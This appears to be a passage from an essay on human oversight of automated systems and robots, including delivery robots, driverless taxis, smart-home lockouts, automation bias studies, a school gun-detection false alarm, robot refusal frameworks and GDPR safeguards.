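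The companies reply that they and wheelchair users want the same thing. Coco found that neither wheelchairs nor its robots could reach parts of a busy street in Los Angeles, and worked out that three new ramps would connect them. It asked the local council office for the ramps, and the city built them. They help wheelchair users, though only when no robot is blocking them. Robot.com, another operator, says its robots should stay off any pavement too narrow for them to pass a wheelchair, though its co-founder would not give a minimum width. West Hollywood now charges the operators fees and fines them for blocking access. It also takes $4 per robot per day from their advertising, and expects to raise between $40,000 and $80,000 a year for accessibility improvements.

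Serve's Yariel Diaz defended the robots as "an option for the consumer", not a mandate. That defense applies only to customers, since pedestrians cannot decline to meet the robots. Some customers also say they had no choice. In October 2026 two men sued Coco and Serve, claiming that the robots had recorded their faces and hands without consent. According to Antena 3's *Roboții livratori sunt acuzați că scanează fețele clienților*, a Romanian report based on the Associated Press, neither man had chosen delivery by robot. Both companies deny collecting biometric data.

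Whether residents get a say depends heavily on where they live. La Spata kept the robots from spreading through his ward, but Serve has since expanded to Chicago's South Side and now operates in 15 wards, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*. Toronto has banned such robots from its pavements since 2021. In Glendale, California, councillors at first did not know which company the robots belonged to. One of them, Ardy Kassakhian, said "no one asked us for permission", according to an article carried by MyJoyOnline. He had also seen a stand-off between a robot and an elderly person.

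Consultation can leave out the people it is meant for. *Responsible Service Robots* (van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which 40 people in Brussels discussed what robots could do for the city. Half were civil servants, 35% came from industry and 15% from universities. They raised sensible worries about surveillance, jobs and vandalism, but nobody took part just as a person who uses the pavement. This matters because, as van der Schoor and colleagues point out, a robot without an operator acts on principles that its designer or company has built in. A passer-by who wants to influence those principles has to do so before she meets the robot.

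### Driverless taxis and the people who answer for them

A driverless taxi can hold up people who are trying to save a life. In January 2023, San Francisco firefighters tried to stop a taxi run by the company Cruise from driving over their hoses. The city's transport agencies told the state regulator that the firefighters succeeded only after they smashed one of its front windows. A human driver would have understood a shout or a raised hand. The lack of a human clearly made things worse in this case, though a switch on the outside of the car might have worked as well as a driver.

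Passengers can usually talk to someone. In December 2024 Mike Johns took a driverless taxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, to the airport in Phoenix, Arizona, and it began circling a car park. He reached the company's support line from inside the car, but the voice on the line could not immediately stop it. Until it stopped, he had no more control over the car than before the call, and he could not simply get out. He said afterwards that he did not know if he had been talking to a person. Johns caught his flight, and Waymo said that the delay was about five minutes and that it had since fixed the software.

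On 20 December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action, and Waymo's taxis stopped in the road in several parts of the city. Waymo attributed the problem to delays in getting human confirmation. Its cars treat a dead traffic light as a junction where everyone must stop and take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that the workers fell behind. Some cars waited and added to the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended its service.

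This can happen quickly. Suppose 20 workers each need half a minute per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. They can easily cope with 30 requests a minute. If a power cut raises the number to 60, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a car joining the queue will wait 15 minutes. The workers are as careful and fast as before, but there are too few of them for an emergency that affects every car at once.

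Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively and rely less on people. This was the right choice if the workers had rarely caught a real mistake, because waiting for them to confirm the car's plan then made the jams worse for little benefit. But if the workers had sometimes prevented a crash, the company should have hired more of them or taken the cars off the road sooner.

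### Locked out at home

In May 2023 Brandon Jackson, an engineer in Maryland, found that his Amazon smart speakers had stopped working. He called the company and learned that a delivery driver had accused him of making a racist remark through his doorbell. Nobody had been at home. The doorbell had played an automatic message offering help, and the driver had apparently misheard it. Jackson sent in his video recordings, but he did not get his account back until about a week after the delivery. Amazon later confirmed that he had not behaved inappropriately.

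Jackson did not deserve this, and people were involved from the beginning. A person accused him, and Amazon acted before anyone had asked him what happened. The driver was entitled to protection from abuse, and the company could have protected him by pausing deliveries to the house while it investigated. It did not need to cut off the speakers, which had nothing to do with the complaint. Jackson could still control many of his lights through a rival company's system. A customer whose front door and calls for help depended on the same account would have been much worse off.

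Jackson's lockout is also an example of domination, because Amazon would have had the same power over his speakers even if the driver had heard correctly. He may not have noticed this power until the company used it.

On a hot day in August 2022, about 22,000 households in Colorado were unable to turn their air conditioning back up for several hours after their electricity company, Xcel Energy, raised the settings of their smart thermostats to save power during an emergency. They had joined the scheme voluntarily, in return for a $100 credit and a yearly payment, and could normally overrule such changes. Many did not realise that the company could take this option away.

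Somebody at the company made the decision, presumably with good reason, since a blackout would have left people with no cooling. Susienka could object that nobody considered any household in particular. A customer with a heart condition may well have had a stronger claim to cool air than her neighbour, and the thermostat could not take this into account. But a human who adjusted thousands of thermostats by hand would not have known about her either. She needed a button to opt out, or at least a number to call. If too many people used the button, the company could have asked for a reason, or offered to pay those who did not opt out.

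### No human, bad design or no say

The incidents sort better by what would have prevented the harm than by whether a human was involved.

| Incident | Human part at the time | First answer | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackerman's crossing | Remote staff on call | Within two hours of her posts | A waiting place away from the ramp |
| Coco's shelter crash | Operator chose the route | Staff came to clear up | A rule against driving through shelters |
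| Gordon-Washington's complaint | People answered the phone | At once, but mostly from the wrong offices | One well-known place to report faults |
| Fire hoses | Nobody in the car | None in time | A way for crews to stop the car |
| Power cut | Remote staff had to confirm | Too late for some cars | Fewer confirmations or more staff |
| Jackson's lockout | Driver accused him | About a week to put right | Hearing him first |
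| Thermostats | Company ordered the change | Control returned after hours | A way to opt out |

Only in the fire hose case was the lack of a human close to being the whole problem, and even there the firefighters would not have needed a driver if they could have stopped the car themselves. An attendant beside the robot would have made Ackerman safer, but someone watching from an office would not have been enough. During the power cut, the cars stood still because they were waiting for people. Jackson's trouble began with a human mistake, which someone could have corrected in an afternoon by watching his video.

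Bad design explains more of these cases. The robot was in the ramp because of its map, the sensors missed clean glass, and the thermostat override stopped working when people most wanted it. Someone at Starship chose or approved the map, and someone at Xcel decided when the override would stop working. This fits the view that the people behind a machine make the decisions, and suggests they can often prevent a repeat for less than it would cost to hire someone to watch.

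Better design would not resolve all the complaints. If every Starship robot had waited in the right place, Ackerman would have crossed safely, but she would have had no more say over whether delivery robots should use her pavement. Robertson is asking for a public hearing and clear rules, not for a person to accompany each robot, and better sensors would not satisfy him. A company also could not satisfy Glendale's councillors by telling them afterwards whose robots they were.

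## Whether bringing a human back protects people

Suppose the housing provider responds to complaints by putting a night porter in an office with a screen. Whenever the system classifies someone at the front door as confused, the porter sees a picture and the word "confused", and the door stays shut until he presses a release button. The provider can now say that a human reviews every case, but nobody the system flags can leave if the porter falls asleep.

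### What a reviewer needs

People want a reviewer for different reasons. The porter might catch the software's mistakes, show mercy, or be someone the resident can hold to account.

To catch a mistake, the porter needs evidence that the software lacked or misread. He can learn little about whether an old woman is lucid from a picture of her in a coat, but an intercom would let him ask where she is going. He also needs time to ask, and permission to open the door if her answer satisfies him. Control is not enough without good information. In Chicago, for example, a remote operator steered a delivery robot through a bus shelter. To show mercy, the porter needs wider authority, because he may have to open the door even when the software has applied the provider's rule correctly. If the provider reprimands him every time he does this, he will soon stop, even though the system still lets him open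 the door.

He also needs a reason to disagree. If he lets a resident out and she breaks her hip on the ice, the provider will ask him to explain himself. If he keeps a lucid resident in, she may complain in the morning, but he can blame the software, so agreeing with the software is safer for him. Susienka expects similar pressure on experts who review an AI system's output. She doubts that they would often overrule it unless their incentives changed, and changing them would probably sacrifice some of the efficiency that makes AI attractive.

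All this affects whether it is fair to hold the porter responsible for the result. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warned in 2019 that supervisors with only partial control may become "moral crumple zones", absorbing blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. If the provider gives the porter only five seconds per case and no intercom, the provider should take most of the blame for what he misses.

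### Losing track of a process

Even a porter with enough time and authority may not notice that something is wrong. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this problem in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with an expert system, a program that chooses between options. Across five levels of automation, the program did nothing, gave advice, acted with the participant's consent, acted unless the participant vetoed its choice, or decided everything.

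When the expert system failed and participants had to decide for themselves, those who had relied on full automation took longer than those who had worked manually. They had taken in the basic facts about as well but understood less of what the facts meant. The loss was smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause was probably the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving information about it.

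Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem, although the people it affects are often officially on the loop, meaning they watch and can step in. A few extra seconds may not matter in a navigation exercise but would to a driver whose car suddenly hands back control. The porter has more time, and he judges separate cases instead of taking over a moving vehicle. But he no longer walks the corridors, so he may not know that this resident goes out most nights and always comes back.

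### Agreeing with a wrong answer

Attentive reviewers can still make mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists use a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

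| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the machine's suggestion was wrong. They could see the whole mammogram, so a lack of information does not explain their errors. But neighbouring ratings on the rating scale can be hard to tell apart, and people may defer less when the machine's mistake is obvious.

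An AI system's advice can also keep influencing people after it stops. In three experiments for *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had people classify images in a simulated medical diagnosis. Those helped by an AI system with a consistent bias tended to repeat its errors, and they went on making them after the help stopped. The participants were not doctors, who might have been harder to sway. But the result suggests that a porter who spends a year with the door system could learn to see confusion wherever the system flags it, and would then be a poor check on it.

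Human review may protect people better if the reviewer forms a judgement before seeing the machine's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge defendants in invented criminal cases. Participants judged less accurately when they saw incorrect advice from a supposed AI system before reaching their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. The porter's screen could therefore show him the resident and let him talk to her before it displays the word "confused".

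None of this would help a resident whose call the software has dismissed, because nothing appears on the screen. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied the effect of missing alerts in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Participants with a usually reliable automated aid missed more of the events it failed to announce than participants who watched the instruments without an aid. A porter who waits for alerts may likewise stop listening for the resident.

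People may defer to human advisers as much as to machines, though. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. They found no sign that people followed advice from an algorithm more than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person it was about, whichever source it came from. A porter might therefore overrule the system for residents he thinks of as sharp and trust it about the rest.

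### Green's case against relying on oversight

Many governments rely on reviewers anyway, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), the public policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made without a human. Others stress that officials must be free to overrule the algorithm, or require human involvement to be "meaningful".

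Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also thinks the policies can make matters worse, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and leave its front-line staff to take the blame.

He would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it. For the housing block, the provider might test the porter with staged cases in which it knows whether the person at the door is lucid. If the porter approved the lock every time, the provider could no longer offer him as a safeguard.

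### When reviewers do help

Reviewers who miss many errors can still reduce harm. In the earlier example, the door holds nine lucid and nine confused residents and lets one confused resident out. If each lucid person held counts as 1 unit of harm and each confused person let out counts as 4, the total is 13. A porter who releases four of the lucid residents and none of the confused ones misses most of the errors, but he reduces the total to 9. If he also releases one confused resident, the total goes back up to 13. If he releases two, it reaches 17, which is more harm than the door would cause without him.

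Human reviewers can catch some of a system's errors in real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, describes a child-maltreatment hotline where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They also had information from the calls, so they could notice when a score did not fit. This is stronger evidence about how people review scores at work than an experiment with invented cases, although it covers only one hotline.

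Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. A porter who knows the residents well may therefore improve on the results of a mediocre detector, while a call-centre worker who doesn't know them might worsen the results of a good one.

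### A cancelled alarm in Baltimore County

A reviewer can also be right and still fail to protect anyone. On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen had a bag of crisps with him as he waited with friends outside Kenwood High School in Maryland after football practice. The school's cameras ran Omnilert's gun-detection software. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police and a local councilman, gives all the times in the table except the dispatch time. The dispatch time comes from the students' lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

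| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. In the lawsuit they filed in November 2026, four students say that officers handcuffed and searched all of them. According to the official timeline, the cancellation came 17 minutes before the first officer arrived, although CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* could give the impression that it came after the search.

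Before the school system received the alert, Omnilert's own monitoring staff had looked at the image and mistakenly passed it on as a gun. A company spokesman told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that the object still looked like a gun to most people. Allen said that when police showed him the image, "it looked like a bag of chips". According to the lawsuit, the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%. That figure might have swayed the monitoring staff, but no public evidence shows that it did.

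The district's reviewers then corrected the mistake within two minutes. They had the picture, enough time and the formal authority to end the matter. Under the district's procedure, only its safety staff validate or cancel alerts, and principals receive them only for information. But the cancellation could not stop someone who had missed it from making a phone call.

The state's inspector general for education investigated how the principal had missed the cancellation. According to The Banner, the inspector general found that someone who enlarged the picture on a phone could overlook the text message announcing it. The principal had opened the video from the original alert and zoomed in. She told investigators that she had tried to contact safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds. The lawsuit accuses her of sending a screenshot to the school's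 police officer without checking whether the alert was still active.

The rules were of little help to her. The district's spokesperson first said she had followed protocol by telling the school's police officer, then clarified that principals should go to the central safety office. The district said it had trained principals before switching the system on, but the inspector general could not confirm this because there were no attendance records. A principal who thinks a pupil may be about to shoot someone also has a strong reason to call for help first and check the procedure later.

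The police also had a chance to stop the response. Ten people in the police department had received the alert, and Omnilert told WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*) that everyone who received it also received the cancellation. Yet the officers heading to the school were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon". The students' lawyer asks why none of the ten told them otherwise. The suit also claims that the officers had the picture and did not look at it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on these claims.

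Omnilert's staff could have prevented the incident by rejecting the image. Once they had forwarded it, the failure was in communication between the people who cancelled the alert and the people who acted on it. A fourth reviewer in the safety office would not have helped, but a dispatcher who checked the alert's status before sending anyone would have. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, recommends this check on its page *Omnilert*. Charles County, elsewhere in Maryland, sends alerts only to its security team. Its safety director said the county had had no false positives and that limiting who sees an alert prevents miscommunication.

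Officials nevertheless defended the system by citing human review. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, the superintendent says that the program did what it was supposed to do and that "humans have to verify" its alerts. This is close to what Green fears, since officials used the human check as a reason to call the system sound after that check had failed to protect anyone.

The incident does not show that review was generally useless in Baltimore County. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports the inspector general's finding that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded required a call to the police. So of every 1,000 flagged objects, about 40 would reach the school system and fewer than one would need the police. It is unclear how much of the filtering people did, but without the filtering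 the district would have received 25 times as many alerts. The lawsuit's claim that more than 99% of the alerts were false is less precise, since some of them concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

Those figures also leave out guns the software misses. A student wounded in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, claiming that its system was running but failed to detect the gunman's pistol before he fired. If that is right, the reviewers had no alert to check before the shooting began.

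### Who is looking through the camera

A reviewer has to see a situation to judge it, which may mean seeing a teenager on a bench outside a school or somebody undressed at home.

*A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet*, Eileen Guo's December 2022 article in MIT Technology Review, reported that intimate pictures taken in 2020 by test versions of iRobot's Roomba robot vacuum cleaner had ended up on social media. iRobot sent images to Scale AI, a firm that hires workers to label training images, and workers in Venezuela posted some of them in online groups. One picture showed a woman on the toilet, and another showed a child lying on a hallway floor.

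iRobot said that the robots were not the ones it sold to the public, that the people who tested them had agreed in writing to send it data, including video, and that the robots carried a sticker warning of recording. Some testers told Guo later that they felt misled, because they had not realised that humans would look at the pictures. Agreeing to let a machine process a video is different from agreeing to let a stranger watch it. The labellers were training software and had no power to correct a robot in someone's home, but an operator who can intervene needs the same kind of view, and needs it live.

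Companies now offer household robots that work this way. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot. If NEO cannot do a chore on its own, its owner can book a session in which a company employee sees through its cameras and moves its body. When Joanna Stern tried the robot for the Wall Street Journal, a human operator controlled everything it did. 1X said owners would have to approve each session, and could blur people and mark parts of the home as off limits.

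These controls are valuable, but they make the operator less useful as a safeguard. If the software blurs a woman's face, the operator may not see that she is in pain, and if the bathroom is off limits, he cannot find her after a fall there. The controls also belong to the owner, who may be her son. Visitors and home carers may not know that someone is watching.

Human review can cancel one of the main benefits of a care robot. Someone who dreads having a stranger undress her gains little from a bathing robot if a stranger is watching through its camera. The resident also loses some privacy to the porter at the front door, even if he records nothing, because she has to explain her walk to him. An intercom that stays off until she presses a button would be less intrusive, since she would decide when to bring in a human, but it would not protect a resident too confused to use it.

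### A reviewer who approves everything

Suppose that after a month the porter has approved every lock the system proposed. In the example, half the people the system flags are lucid, so he wrongly approves nine of every 18 locks he reviews. His approval rate alone does not prove he is careless, because approving every lock would be right if the system never made a mistake.

Whether Susienka bears the moral weight of his decisions depends on how he reaches them. If he passes on the system's output without endorsing it for the particular woman at the door, nobody bears that weight, whatever his job title. If he thinks about each resident and honestly agrees every time, he bears it, even when he is wrong. The log would look the same in both cases. Giving someone a real choice also doesn't guarantee that they feel its weight. According to the students' lawsuit, when the school's police officer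 told the Kenwood principal that the gun had been a bag of crisps, she replied "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking".

People who see the wrong as a loss of freedom care less about what the porter thinks, because the resident still needs permission to leave her home and another person can now refuse it. They would rather put a handle on the inside of the door, so she can leave without asking, and let the porter offer her a coat.

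Defenders of good machine decisions would compare the results with and without the human reviewer. In the example, the harm is 13 units either way, but having him means the provider pays his wages and the residents give up some privacy. They would either give him what he needs to improve on the system or spend the money on a better system. Huq would probably prefer that he stop reviewing individuals and look for patterns, such as a detector repeatedly flagging residents who walk with a stick.

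If the people behind the machine make the decisions, the provider cannot pass its responsibility to the porter by giving him a button. The provider chose how many doors he watches, what he sees, and what happens to him if he lets the wrong person out. Birhane and van Dijk object to the hidden, badly paid work behind supposedly autonomous systems, so they would have reason to sympathise with him. His manager could have seen in the log that he had released no one for a month, and could have asked why.

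## Procedures against undeserved actions and withheld responses

The timing of a safeguard matters as well as what it does. A manager who studies the log after a month may prevent the same thing from happening to the next resident, but he cannot give this resident the walk she missed. A provider's complaints procedure can be excellent and still be no use to anyone at 2 a.m.

### Before the machine acts

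Notice is the easiest safeguard to provide. Before the resident signs her tenancy agreement, she should learn that software may keep the front door shut at night, what evidence it uses, and how she can get the door open anyway. A sign beside the door should repeat how to get it open, because few people remember in the middle of the night what they read when they moved in. Notice also matters to people who never signed anything, such as Ackerman, who found no public information about how to deal with Pittsburgh's delivery robots. But a sign doesn't open the door, and someone with dementia may be unable to follow its instructions.

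The provider can also ask the resident what she wants long before she is at the door. Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025), in *Safeguarding Autonomy*, write that people should be able to decide when they give up autonomy and in what form. They describe a model that divides the capacity to make a decision into four abilities: expressing a choice, understanding the facts, appreciating their significance, and reasoning consistently. A nurse could go through these with the resident in advance. The resident might not know what day it is and still understand that the path is icy and that nobody would find her quickly if she fell. A detector that measures her walk cannot detect whether she understands this.

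*When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019), a paper on consent between people and robots, argues that a robot's software must be able to represent whether someone can consent, and whether they have consented voluntarily and with the information they need. A note of the afternoon's conversation would give the door system better information than its sensors do, though the note goes out of date as her condition changes.

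The strongest safeguard at this stage is a limit on what the machine may do by itself. The door system could open the door, give a warning, switch on a light and ring for staff without asking anyone. It would need a human's approval to keep a resident in, report her to the police or discard a call for help. Because the limit depends on the type of act, it protects her even when the software is wrong about her.

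HRI Value Compass' *Agency*, a guide to values in robot design, supports such a limit, holding that a robot should never physically constrain its user or force her to do something. In research it cites, participants rejected physical restraint outright, even as a form of help, but accepted repeated reminders to take medication. An absolute ban would go too far, though, since a robot should be able to stop a child who is about to run into traffic. Designers can keep that exception narrow by limiting how long a restraint may last. Holding the child back takes a few seconds, whereas a lock that stays shut for six hours leaves plenty of time to fetch somebody.

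### While the person is waiting

A machine yields by default if it gives way to people whenever it is uncertain, gets no answer or breaks down. Locksmiths already choose between electric locks that open when the power goes off ("fail-safe") and ones that stay locked ("fail-secure"). The designers of the door system have to make the same choice for when the software is uncertain. For the call button, yielding means treating every call as real until a person has spoken to the caller.

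Yielding may require more than stopping. The robot in Ackerman's way was already standing still, so a stop button would have left it there. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a robot still affects the space around it after it is turned off. Ackerman needed the robot to move off the ramp, while the firefighters needed the taxi to stay where it was. A designer therefore has to work out how each machine should move, or whether it should stay still, to let people get on with what they are doing.

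A handle on the inside of the door is the simplest manual override. It works without electricity and without anyone else being awake, but it is no use to a resident who has fallen in her bathroom.

The resident needs a human who must answer within a set time. A promise to respond "as soon as possible" is hard to enforce, so the provider should set a limit, such as two minutes. It should also decide in advance what happens when the time runs out, because otherwise the resident can only complain about the missed deadline. The door could open by itself, and an unanswered call could go to a second person and then to the emergency services.

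Suppose the night worker and the manager on call each miss one call in ten. If their lapses are unrelated, they will both miss only one call in 100. But if their phones depend on the same network, a single fault can cut off both, so the second phone adds much less protection than that. Staff can also miss a deadline when many people need help at once, as happened to Waymo's remote workers in the San Francisco power cut. This is another reason to have the door open automatically when nobody answers.

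### How a robot can refuse a request

Sometimes a machine should refuse what a person asks. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, set out five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts a request:

1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do it.
2. Capacity: it is physically able to do it.
3. Priority and timing: it can do it right now.
4. Social role: its role obliges it to do this for the person.
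5. Permissibility: doing it breaks no normative principle.

They combine the last two in a rule for when a robot α should adopt a goal φ:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts a goal if it has an obligation to achieve it and no permission to leave it undone. In the demonstration, the robot has that permission only when the goal is unsafe, meaning that it might harm anyone, including the robot.

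The software first checks that the speaker wants the robot to do something. It then looks for a plan, and if it finds none, the robot replies that it does not know how. Next the software applies the rule. If the request fails, the software looks up the fact responsible and uses it to explain why. If the request passes, the software checks whether the attempt has failed, and again gives any reason it has for the failure. The robot replies "Okay" only when the request has passed every check.

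Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated this with a small Nao robot at the edge of a raised surface. When a person told it to walk forward, it declined because its sonar detected nothing to stand on. The person repeated the command, and the robot objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot's rule about edges allows exceptions, so it accepted the promise and walked when the person asked again.

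Suppose the resident asks the front door to open. The system has instructions for opening it, the bolt works and no other task takes priority, so it can refuse only on the fourth or fifth condition. She would learn which from an honest explanation. If residents have no authority to open the door after eleven, she learns that the provider's policy is the obstacle, not how she walked down the hall. If the reason is the cold, she can answer that she has a coat and is only crossing the courtyard to see a neighbour. Like the promise to catch the robot, her answer could change the outcome immediately.

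The rules would need changes before anyone used them for a door. An old woman on a dark path might always come to harm, so "might harm anyone" would justify refusing her every night. The robot also had no means of checking the promise, and Briggs and Scheutz wrote its explanations for particular cases by hand. In the demonstration, it has obligations only to supervisors and administrators. A delivery robot with the same rules would not have to move for a pedestrian, so it would need another rule obliging it to make way for anyone it obstructs.

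Much of this research concerns commands that a robot should refuse. Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, for example, address human commands that might violate norms and harm people. The resident, by contrast, is asking for something she normally has a right to. When the Nao robot refuses a command, it stays where it is and nobody is worse off, but a door that refuses to open confines someone. People therefore need a way around the door's refusal.

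Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, require such an override for many refusals. A user could override a refusal based on danger to herself, but not one based on danger to other people. This rule would let the resident out. One of their examples does not fit it. A blind man tells his robot guide dog to go at a green light just as a driver runs a red light. Slavkovik and colleagues think he should not be able to override the dog's refusal, although the danger is to him.

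The difference is probably that he does not know about the car. If so, a person should be able to override a refusal once she knows about the danger, and an explanation gives her that knowledge. The door could warn the resident about the ice, open if she still wants to go, and alert the staff in case she did not understand the warning.

Slavkovik and colleagues would also require anyone who overrides a machine to show that they have the authority to do so and to accept liability. This may suit a surgeon who overrules a medical robot. In a housing block, it would let the provider demand that a frightened woman accept liability for any fall before letting her out. She can be responsible for choosing to go out while the provider remains responsible for clearing the ice.

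A refusal can also offer help. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a robot whose supervisor tells it to lift an overloaded crate. In one version the robot expresses worry, and in another it offers to fetch a dolly. The door system could likewise say that a member of staff is on the way. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) cites a finding that people may like a robot less if the politeness of its refusal does not match the seriousness of their request. A woman who wants some air has done nothing wrong, so a reprimand would be out of place.

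### The morning after

*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the legal scholar Danielle Citron, proposed many of the safeguards that apply after a decision. Due process is the American constitutional guarantee that the government will follow fair procedures, usually including notice and a hearing, when it takes away someone's liberty or property. Citron found that automated systems for welfare and other public programmes often gave people inadequate notice and kept no usable record of how they reached their decisions. In Colorado, programmers had put hundreds of incorrect rules into the benefits software, so people lost help they were legally entitled to.

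Citron wanted such systems to keep audit trails of the facts and rules behind each decision. She also wanted officials who hold hearings to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. The constitutional guarantee does not normally bind a private housing company, but the company can keep the same kind of record. For each locked door, the record should contain the sensor readings, the threshold in force, what the system did and whom it alerted.

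A record of dismissed calls is not enough, because nobody has a reason to open it. A member of staff could visit everyone whose call the system dismissed, no later than the next morning. The visits would also show how often the dismissals were wrong, which the button cannot detect. But a log of when residents go out and ask for help is a privacy risk, so the provider should delete it once the time for complaints has passed.

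A resident who receives the record may be unable to use it. De Groot warns that people can be given a right to an explanation without regard to whether they are able to use it. A woman with failing eyesight, for example, needs a reason she can understand rather than a page of probabilities, and perhaps a relative or an advocate of her choice to argue for her.

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban examine how that argument should work and call for an individual right to contest AI decisions. They distinguish contestation procedures by whether they follow precise rules or a general standard, and by whether they provide only a process or also give people substantive rights. A duty to reply to the resident within 24 hours is a precise rule, while a duty to reply promptly is a standard. Both concern only process, so a provider could comply by rejecting every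 complaint on time. The resident would gain a substantive right if the provider also had to remove the word "confused" from her profile whenever it could not prove that the label was correct.

If she wins, the provider should change her profile before the next night and look for other residents with the same problem. Compensation cannot give her back the walk, but it gives the provider a financial reason to keep this from happening again.

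EU law already combines several of these safeguards for people who find work through apps. The Platform Work Directive, discussed in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026), requires human oversight and human review of automated decisions. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. A worker who asks for a review must get a written answer within two weeks, and if the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. Two weeks is fairly quick for a dispute about work, but too slow to help someone stuck behind a locked door.

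### What would have helped that night

The table applies the safeguards to the resident's two complaints.

| Safeguard | Locked door | Unanswered call |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Helps if it describes another way out | Helps if it gives another number |
| Human approval required | Frees her at once | Gets her call to a person |
| Inside handle | Frees her at once | No help |
| Explained refusal | Frees her if she can answer or override it | Tells her to seek help elsewhere |
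| Two-minute deadline | Frees her if the door then opens | Helps if the call then goes to someone else |
| Record, reasons and contestation | Help next month | Help next month |
| Compensation | Comes too late | Comes too late |

A door handle and a rule that every call must ring a telephone would have dealt with both complaints without a better detector. The later safeguards are still worth having, because somebody who is locked in once may be locked in again. But a provider that offers only those safeguards leaves the resident unprotected on the night of the incident.

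### A bolt as a legal decision

The best-known legal protection against automated decisions is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The typical example is an automatic refusal of credit. It isn't obvious that the article applies to a robot's decision to bolt a door.

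The GDPR's preamble states that a decision "may include a measure", which could cover a physical act. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice also interpreted "decision" broadly. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a person a lender then turned down. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

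Under this ruling, the company that supplies the label "confused" in the housing block cannot escape Article 22 simply because the provider locks the door. Nor can the provider easily escape it by employing a porter who always follows the label. The court intended its reasoning to prevent this kind of gap in protection.

It is less certain that one night indoors is significant enough. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities mention decisions that significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, that have a prolonged effect, or that lead to exclusion or discrimination. A lock that keeps a woman from leaving her home plausibly meets the first description, and a lock that does so every night also meets the second. A dismissed call is harder to classify. The system evaluated her and denied her something, like a bank refusing a loan, but the provider might say that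 a call about dropped glasses was trivial. Whether a dismissal is significant ought to depend on what it could lead to.

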